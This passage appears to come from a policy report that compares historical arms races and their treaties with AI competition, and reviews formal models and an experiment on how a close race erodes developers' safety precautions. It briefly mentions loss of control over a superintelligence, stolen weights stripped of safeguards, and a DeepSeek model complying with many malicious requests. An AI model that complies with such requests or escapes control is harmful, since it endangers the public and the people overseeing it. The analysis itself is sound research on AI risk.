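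The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 tried to stop a naval race by limiting the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it needed to defend only the western Pacific, while the other two had interests in several oceans. The United States also agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands west of Hawaii, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". According to Jervis, the unequal numbers came close to giving both sides equal security.

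However, the treaty did not limit the total number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, which let competition continue. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and the navies soon began building cruisers up to that cap. The lack of a limit on numbers also helped make the ratio acceptable to Japan, whose smaller ships could weaken an American fleet as it crossed the ocean.

Even friendly countries found parity hard to define. The United States and Britain had accepted equality in battleships, but their 1927 talks in Geneva on cruisers failed. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer, heavier ones to operate far from its bases, and each could present its preferred fleet as parity.

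The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Japan asked for 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners assumed that an attacker needed a fleet about one and a half times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times as large at 60%. A Japanese spokesman concluded that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's control of its home waters. The two demands were also incompatible in the sense used above, since 0.7 divided by 0.6 is 1.17.

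Japan accepted a compromise over its admirals' strong objections. But by then Japanese politics was changing, and in 1931 the army seized Manchuria. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in early 1936 it walked out of new talks after the other powers refused it full equality. The limits expired at the end of that year.

The ratios lasted 14 years and saved all three countries the cost of a battleship race, so matching by agreement can work for a considerable time. But they depended on Japan wanting mainly to protect what it had. Once Japan intended to conquer much of Asia, it needed a fleet that could keep the United States out of the whole region, and no ratio could have satisfied both countries. Limits on AI would face the same risk if a government that signed for defensive reasons later changed its aims.

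### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In late 1959 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 140 to 200 missile launchers by mid-1961, and some Air Force estimates were much higher. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was well ahead.

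The United States expanded its forces anyway, and by 1967 had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union, humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then built up rapidly and overtook the United States in land-based missiles around the end of the decade. Robert McNamara, who oversaw the American expansion as defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

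This resembles the example of two sides that overestimate each other, but the error was far larger than 10%, and the Soviet leadership encouraged it by boasting about missiles it did not have. American decisions also reflected pressure from the armed services and Congress, which wanted even more missiles, so better intelligence alone might not have prevented the build-up. Better intelligence did end the scare, but only after governments had made plans and promises that were hard to reverse. Similarly, a country that conceals weak AI models to look stronger could provoke the build-up it hopes to avoid.

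### Nuclear parity

By about 1970 the two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, and they tried to write this parity into agreements through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The Soviet totals were higher, but the agreement did not count bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both.

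Senator Henry Jackson objected to the lower American numbers. Congress adopted his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, which would later fall to 2,250. The United States had 2,283 at the time and the Soviet Union had 2,504, so the equal ceiling at first required the Soviet Union to cut its forces and allowed the United States to add to its own. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

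Meanwhile competition moved to warheads, which SALT I had not counted, as it had moved to cruisers in the 1920s. The United States had begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy missile to be reasonably sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy half of its rival's. With ten per missile, it could target all 1,000 enemy missiles with 200 of its own and keep 800 in reserve. The countries have equal numbers of missiles in both cases, but only the second gives each a strong reason to fire first.

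Submarines were the main protection against this because they were much harder to find. Jervis argues that they also remove the need to match a rival's build-up. A missile on a submarine does not threaten other submarines, so each country can decide how much destruction is enough to deter an attack and ignore how many missiles its rival has. A defence that might protect cities from retaliation does threaten the other side, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside SALT I, strictly limited such defences. Jervis cites it as a rare example of a treaty that limits a recognisable kind of weapon.

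If each side can retaliate after any attack, it is unclear why equal totals should matter. Jervis considers whether other countries might read a larger arsenal as a sign of greater resolve, and whether a country with more missiles might win a limited nuclear war by wearing down its rival's forces. But he argues that both depend largely on what leaders believe. If the weaker side convinces its rival that extra missiles are meaningless, the stronger side gains nothing from having them. On this reasoning, the Jackson amendment may have made numbers more important by showing the world that Americans thought they were.

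Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who favours nuclear superiority, disagrees. In a 2013 study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, he found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He argues that a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats by states with and without nuclear weapons and found that a larger arsenal did not make threats more successful. Kroenig's result is based on a small number of crises, many involving the United States, whose conventional forces and other interests may explain its success. Superiority may help in a crisis, but the evidence is too weak to justify a race for it.

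Countries building AI have no agreed level of capability that counts as enough. Nuclear planners could at least estimate how many surviving warheads would destroy a rival's cities. Without a similar threshold, a government is more likely to try to match its rival's models.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Researchers have asked whether states respond to each other's build-ups and whether such races end in war. Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914, and took the accelerating growth in spending as support for them. But a country's own arms industry, or fear of a third country, could produce the same growth even if the rivals weren't responding to each other. Smith reports limited evidence that stable equations of this type describe real military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted them better than most from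 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether disputes were more likely to become wars if the two countries had been in an arms race. He multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates in military spending before each dispute and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes preceded by a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others. Wallace published this during the US debate over SALT II and noted its implications for that debate.

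Two of Wallace's methods make this striking result doubtful. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make one country's build-up look like a race, since rates of 25% and 4% give the same product as two rates of 10%. He also counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of countries, so a few connected events supplied most of his wars. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce the result using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both countries had increased military spending by at least 8% a year for three years, and he combined disputes that belonged to the same war. The difference shrank so much that chance could easily explain it.

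Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war in every case, and the link held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Douglas Gibler and colleagues (2005) identified races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. This was an important improvement because a list of disputes would leave out any race that deterred both countries from confronting each other. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. The last row of the table gives figures from a provisional recount that used newer data and a similar approach. It counts a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

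| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Recount with newer data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The later figures suggest that an arms race is a warning sign, since disputes that follow one are about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars. But about three-quarters of the disputes that follow a race still do not become wars, and in the newest data 180 of 200 wars began without a race.

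The figures also don't show that races cause wars. Countries arm when they expect to fight, and hostile countries are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose that 100 disputes involve bitter rivals and 200 involve milder ones. A race precedes 60 of the bitter rivals' disputes and 20 of the milder rivals'. With or without a race, 30% of the bitter rivals' disputes become wars, as do 5% of the milder rivals'. Then 19 of the 80 disputes after a race become wars, or 24%, compared with 21 of the other 220, or about 10%. This is close to Sample's result, though racing has no effect in the example.

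In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl replied to Sample that researchers still needed to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing disputes between long-standing rivals helps because these countries are all hostile to some degree, though some are more hostile than others.

An arms race might even prevent war. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that two nuclear powers become safer once each has enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, and that disarming could take them back through a more dangerous stage. A critique, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, shows that their result depends on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch a nuclear attack and what such a war would be like. The argument is plausible for large, well-protected arsenals, but it gives countries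 still building theirs little reason to feel safe.

### Whether equals are more likely to fight

A country can match its rival without an arms race, so researchers have also studied how the balance of power itself relates to war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 cases of competition between the leading powers since 1860. They found no wars when one side was clearly stronger, or when the two sides were equal and neither was overtaking the other. When the sides were equal and one was overtaking the other, five of ten cases ended in war.

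This suggests that catching up is more dangerous than being level, though there are only ten cases. If so, a policy of parity in AI would be worrying, since a follower has to catch up before it can be equal. But Organski and Kugler measured power by national output, which changes over decades and is hard for a rival to reverse. A country that loses its lead in AI might hope to regain it with the next model, and so have less reason to fight while it still can.

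Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered nearly every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. He found that war was less likely when one state was at least ten times as powerful as the other, but sharing a border had a much larger effect on the likelihood of war. In an earlier study, J. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey found that a more equal distribution of power among all the major powers was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth.

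The evidence leans towards overwhelming superiority being more peaceful than equality. But weak countries may avoid war with much stronger ones by giving in to them, which supporters of parity would not consider a success. The advantage Bremer found also requires a very large gap in power. The United States is unlikely to gain that degree of overall superiority over China, because China will keep its nuclear weapons however far it falls behind in AI.

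### What carries over to AI

The statistics are about soldiers, ships and military budgets, so nobody can use them to calculate the chance of war over AI. The idea that rivals react to each other's buildups applies better, but using it requires knowing what they are trying to match. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, objected that AI is a large collection of methods and that nobody could say what winning would mean. They also expected AI to improve existing weapons only gradually for the foreseeable future. That forecast is weaker now that models can attack a whole simulated network, but their question about winning is still a good one. A government could, for example, aim to defend its networks as well as its rival does, without matching every model the rival releases.

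Some of Richardson's assumptions fit AI poorly. In his model, a growing stock of weapons becomes more of a burden, which slows the build-up. AI models earn money and can help build their successors, so this effect may be weak. Smith cites work by Brito and Intriligator on military technologies with increasing returns, in which each addition makes the next more productive. A contest over such technologies may have more than one stable outcome, and an agreement might move both sides from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns also tend to strengthen whoever is ahead, which gives those behind a reason to turn to cheaper weapons. A rival that gave up on matching American AI might therefore invest in sabotage.

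Kreps and colleagues' collection includes conflicting views on how much a lead in AI would change the military balance. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear power's weapons in one strike, because the attacker could never test such a strike and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a nuclear power can fall behind in AI without facing conquest, and does not have to answer each of its rival's advances. Karl Mueller warns that leaders may act on what they believe a rival can do, even if they are wrong. His warning is worth taking seriously because many of Europe's generals in 1914 wrongly believed that attacking first would bring a quick victory.

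Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer because states would share an understanding of the risks. Openness would reduce the errors that drive a mismeasurement spiral, but speed would increase them if it left governments less time to check their estimates before responding. A racing country also has good reason to keep its best work secret.

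## Whether a close rival makes developers less careful

A close race can do harm even without leading to war, because a developer with a rival just behind it may skip tests that it would have run with a year's lead. Advocates of a safety margin assume that a developer with a comfortable lead will be more careful, but neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic calculates how much more careful a given lead would make it. Several formal models do, and a 2026 experiment tested how people behaved in a small race.

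### How much care a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

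A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing anything below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the follower gets something from a rival's success. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

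*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If a leader wants to stay in front, its safety level can be at most its lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

For example, if enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and the leader chooses safety of 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to win, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2. The follower would stop there, because it would have to drop below 0.1 to win and already gets 0.1 from losing.

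A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), includes this model as a special case and gives the follower's level of safety. It equals the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 0.5 the follower is half as careful as the leader.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
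|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

At parity neither team takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. The leader always wins in this version of the race, so the follower's weaker precautions never cause a disaster.

The lead is easier to interpret as time. If full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.1 means its rival would need one month to catch up. To take every precaution, the leader needs to be five months ahead at enmity 0.5 and ten months ahead at enmity 1. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would allow one to two years of precautions at enmity 1, and twice as much at enmity 0.5. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for the systems Anthropic has in mind, so we can't tell from the model whether that lead is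 large enough.

Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, in which every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gave half to causes that all the developers valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would in effect halve, and a leader 0.1 ahead could maintain safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. But a winner that made such profits might be powerful enough to break the promise. The idea is harder to apply between states, because much of what they compete for is military security, which a government can't donate the way a company can donate profits.

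### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether it helps if teams know how capable they and their rivals are. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, the most capable team usually wins, and teams gain little by cutting corners. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Top of the capability range | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
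|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Each has an equal chance of winning, and a small cut in safety improves that chance only slightly. The paper suggests that AI developers were close to this position when it was written, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

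A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. When teams know both capabilities, they take risks if they are close. Doubling the range of capabilities cuts the chance that both teams are weak to about a quarter, but it cuts the chance that they are close only to about half. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous than partial knowledge in the last row. At lower enmity, as in the first row, full knowledge is safer because teams that can see a wide gap between them stop cutting corners.

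A government that aims at parity needs good measurements of the capability gap, but two hostile rivals may both drop their precautions if they learn they are equally capable.

### When a small margin doesn't decide the race

So far, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research involves luck, so in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the state with the better performance (capability minus safety) is more likely to win but can still lose. A state that leads by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50.

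The result at parity changes when luck also affects who wins. Solving the model for two states that know they are equal gives each a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), capped at 1, which is full safety. At enmity 0.5, both are fully safe when *m* is 4 or less, but their safety falls to 0.4 when *m* is 10 and 0.08 when *m* is 50. Parity therefore greatly reduces caution only if a very small speed advantage is enough to win.

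Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity of 0.9, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and less safe when it is higher. At low decisiveness, openness helps mainly because weak states discover they are far behind and stop taking risks, but at high decisiveness it mainly shows close rivals how close they are, which leads them to take more risks.

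People who disagree about where AI is heading should therefore also disagree about how much a close race encourages developers to rush. If Aschenbrenner is right about an intelligence explosion, *m* is high and closely matched developers have strong reasons to rush. If Furman, Arbel and Tokson are right that the competition has no finish line, a developer gains much less by skipping tests to release one model early.

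Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 Allied scientists could forecast when a bomb would be ready, and spending rose sharply. In 1945 the Americans tested the bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them worried until the test was over.

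The history fits the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of decisiveness, because enmity also rose when the United States entered the war in December 1941. The events of 1945 fit less well. The project hardly slowed down after Germany surrendered, two months before the test, even though the United States then had no close rival and an enormous lead. The war with Japan gave the Americans another reason to hurry, but the case still shows that a project can keep its pace after the rival that prompted it is gone.

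### Followers that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, looks more closely at the follower. In its model, two states are learning about a new technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version it can build is the one it understands least, so that version is the riskiest. At the top level of knowledge there is no risk. Waiting therefore makes deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to deploy first.

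Catching up with a leader can make a follower safer. In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% if it stays one level below the limit. A follower at the bottom level has no safer version available, so deploying anything carries the 11% risk. If it catches up with a leader at the second level, it can deploy a system as powerful as the one it had before, at a risk of 1%.

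Whether the follower gambles depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its weaker technology. If this product is high, the follower deploys at once, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous. If it is low enough, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. These results hold under a wide range of assumptions about risk and the speed of progress, but not all.

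A leader facing a reckless follower may also deploy a riskier version than it otherwise would, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster that would harm both states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader always becomes more careful as its lead grows, until it is completely safe.

The two models give different results because their assumptions about safety differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can become safer only by slowing down. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety also comes from understanding, which a follower gains as it catches up. A follower that caught up by copying a finished system, without learning how its developers had tested it, would benefit less.

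Stafford and colleagues worry about a follower that is close enough to have a chance of winning but far enough behind to need a gamble, and China's position in late 2026 resembles this. But their model describes a technology whose first successful use gives one side a lasting strategic advantage. In Mazarr's reading, Chinese officials mostly don't expect a severe disadvantage soon, which suggests that Beijing doesn't yet see AI that way.

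Stafford and colleagues also find that a modest improvement in safety can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with enmity of 0.3, one state is ahead, and each deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a risk of disaster. When that risk is just above 20%, both states hold back. If researchers cut it to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely. Only a much larger improvement in safety makes up for the extra deployments.

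This qualifies Rendall and colleagues' hope that rivals can make each other safer by sharing safety methods. Sharing helps if both sides would have deployed anyway, as very hostile rivals might, or if the method removes most of the danger. But a half-finished method could lead a cautious government to think a system is ready.

### Effort in a level race

Economists had already studied how close races affect research spending. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled firms that must complete several uncertain steps to win a patent. They found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap between them shrinks. A firm far behind gains little from completing one more step, and a firm far ahead risks little by easing off.

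A company that works harder because a rival is close need not become less careful, and it could spend some of the extra effort on safety. But if the extra effort speeds up progress, closely matched companies will reach any dangerous capability sooner, even if each takes the same precautions as before. People who want to limit the pace of AI development should therefore worry about parity even if they doubt that it lowers safety standards.

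Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), a study of British industry. As competition increased, innovation (measured by patents) first rose and then fell. They attribute the rise to evenly matched firms innovating to get ahead of each other, and the fall to firms that were behind and stopped trying because competition would take away most of the profit from catching up.

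That study measures competition by how thin profit margins are, so the U doesn't show that a medium-sized gap in capability produces the fastest research. AI may also not have reached the second half of the U, since Chinese companies have kept trying to catch up even while giving away many of their models. The patent models are at least consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that evenly matched rivals feel the most pressure.

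### A small race between people

People may not behave like the calculating players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

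Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose it, each earned 2 units, compared with 1 unit if both were safe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won the main prize of 100 units, worth £2. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% cap, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

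Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players were unsafe 56% of the time under both caps, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their behaviour in the race. The researchers later added the 10% cap, under which players were unsafe 64% of the time. One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the summary statistics and the regressions both show more unsafe play under the 10% cap.

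The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The table shows two of them, with *p*-values in brackets. A positive coefficient means more unsafe choices. The first two columns come from the main analysis, and the third comes from the type of model the researchers registered in advance.

| | Without the player's first choice | With the player's first choice | Preregistered model |
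|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival was unsafe in the last round** | 0.640 (0.001) | 0.607 (0.002) | 0.282 (0.057) |
| **Each step ahead of the rival** | −0.238 (0.113) | −0.296 (0.048) | −0.286 (0.064) |

The coefficient of 0.607 means that a rival's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of being unsafe by about 1.8, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just been safe and were in an average position. By the same calculation, if both players had been safe in the last round, falling one step further behind would turn a 50% chance into about 57%.

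The evidence that position matters is weak, despite the paper's title. The effect is statistically significant (*p* below 0.05) in only one of the three columns, and barely so there. The researchers also chose this analysis after their predictions had failed. The direction of the effect depends on what the player did last. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the coefficients add up to about +0.17 for each step ahead, so those in front were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

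Falling behind may not itself cause players to choose unsafe development. Everyone starts level, so a player can fall behind only by choosing safe development more often than the rival. Someone who likes to alternate would therefore tend to switch to unsafe development after falling behind, even without any fear of losing. In the preregistered model, players who had just been unsafe were much less likely to be unsafe again (a coefficient of −0.620), which hints at such alternation. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would separate fear of losing from a habit of alternating.

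The evidence that players react to a rival's unsafe choice is stronger, though the effect weakens in the preregistered model. That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a difference that could make two players seem to respond to each other when they don't. If the reaction is real, a developer that visibly cuts corners may lower its rival's standards more than the distance between them does.

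Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated which of four simple strategies players should choose. Under the 90% cap, the only stable choice was to start safe and then copy the rival. Under the lower caps, the best choice was to start unsafe, and copying then kept both players unsafe. Real players behaved almost identically under the 60% and 90% caps, so they were not following these incentives closely.

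The experiment also provides little evidence about shared disasters. A setback cost only the winner, and only a few pounds, whereas a disaster in the formal models harms everyone. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own bonus, or less careful if someone else would bear most of the harm.

### Whose system causes the harm

A wide gap may make the leader careful and the follower reckless. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of them is likely to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this by varying how much the loser's precautions affect the overall chance of avoiding a disaster. Solving their model with enmity of 1 and decisiveness of 10 gives the following results.

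| Whose precautions count | Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Only the winner's | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 76% |
| Only the winner's | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 65% |
| Both sides' equally | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Both sides' equally | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 90% |
| Both sides' equally | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 84% |

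The chances of disaster in these rows are high because the example assumes bitter enemies in a decisive race. They aren't forecasts, and the differences between the rows matter more than the values themselves. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a gap of 0.4 makes the leader twice as careful and the follower a third less careful. The leader usually wins, so the overall risk falls.

If both sides' precautions count equally, a gap of 0.2 makes no difference to the risk, because the follower drops exactly as many precautions as the leader adds. A wider gap reduces the risk only after the follower has no precautions left to drop.

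Whatever the gap between them, both sides are also less careful when the precautions of both count. Each side's precautions still slow it down, but half of their effect now depends on what the other side does. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays in the country that makes the cut.

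In the same model, a state that minds disasters less takes fewer precautions, and a more careful rival then cuts its own to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be less careful, because democracies tend to do more to avoid casualties in war. That is weak evidence about AI, although CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models also supports the idea. If autocracies are less careful, the case for keeping a careless follower far behind would be stronger, but only for disasters that the winner alone can cause.

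Loss of control over a superintelligence is the clearest example of such a disaster. If it happened, it would probably happen first to whoever was ahead, so the leader's precautions would matter most. A lead then reduces the risk if the leader uses the extra time for safety, unless the follower is close and desperate enough to gamble.

For misuse, the follower's precautions matter as much as the leader's. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological virus needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. If the leader guards such a model well and the follower releases an equivalent eight months later without safeguards, the leader's care has delayed misuse by eight months. That may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but it is probably too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

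## How the logic changes when capability can be copied

Rivals can copy much of what goes into an AI system, so a follower that matches the leader's model eight months later may not have repeated all the leader's work. Most theories of arms races assume that rivals must build their own weapons to match each other, as countries did with battleships and missiles. Copying therefore changes both how much advantage a lead gives and who reaches parity.

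### A missile and a trained model

Developing a new missile is expensive, and each additional one still costs a good deal because a factory has to build it from new materials. Developing a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and skilled work, but making a second copy takes only as long as copying some files.

| | Missile | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **The first one** | Expensive | Expensive |
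| **Each further one** | Needs materials and a factory | Costs almost nothing to copy, but needs chips to run |
| **Effect of use** | Destroys it | Leaves it unchanged |
| **Counting** | Satellites and inspectors can count launchers | Nobody can reliably count copies of a file |
| **Recall** | The owner can withdraw or dismantle it | Nobody can withdraw weights that others have downloaded |

The United States and the Soviet Union could define missile parity with a number, such as 2,400 launchers and bombers each. A count of model copies would mean little, because an idle copy does nothing and its owner can always make more. The number of copies a country can run at once depends on its chips, which are physical and easier to count.

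Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than theft of a missile, because copying the weights leaves the owner's files unchanged.

### What a follower can and cannot copy

Followers can learn from a leader's methods, outputs and weights. Methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Anyone with access to a model can collect its answers and train another model on them (distillation). A developer can release its weights openly, or someone can steal them.

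A published method shows the follower what works, but the follower still has to train its own model. Outputs help mainly with the skills that the follower asks about. Weights provide the whole model, which the follower can adapt or strip of its safeguards. But they don't show how the leader chose its training data or which experiments failed, so a follower with stolen weights may match today's model and still be unable to build the next one.

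Compute can't be copied. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Skilled people can move, but a researcher who joins the follower no longer works for the leader. The follower also needs enough compute to serve customers. NDTV reported that less than two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot was close to the limit of its computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers.

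A follower can still build a good model with much less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which got about the same overall score less than seven months later. Grok 4 may be an extreme case, since OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher. Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The comparison also doesn't show how much compute Moonshot saved by copying, since its own researchers may have found more efficient methods.

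### How long open models take to catch up

Researchers have measured diffusion best in open models, whose weights are published. Epoch AI estimates that these models trailed the closed frontier by four months in early 2026. The estimate counts an open model as matching an earlier closed one unless the closed model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

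Like other comparisons based on public tests and released models, this one may make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because some outside hosts run open models badly.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such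 simulations. Neither result shows whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

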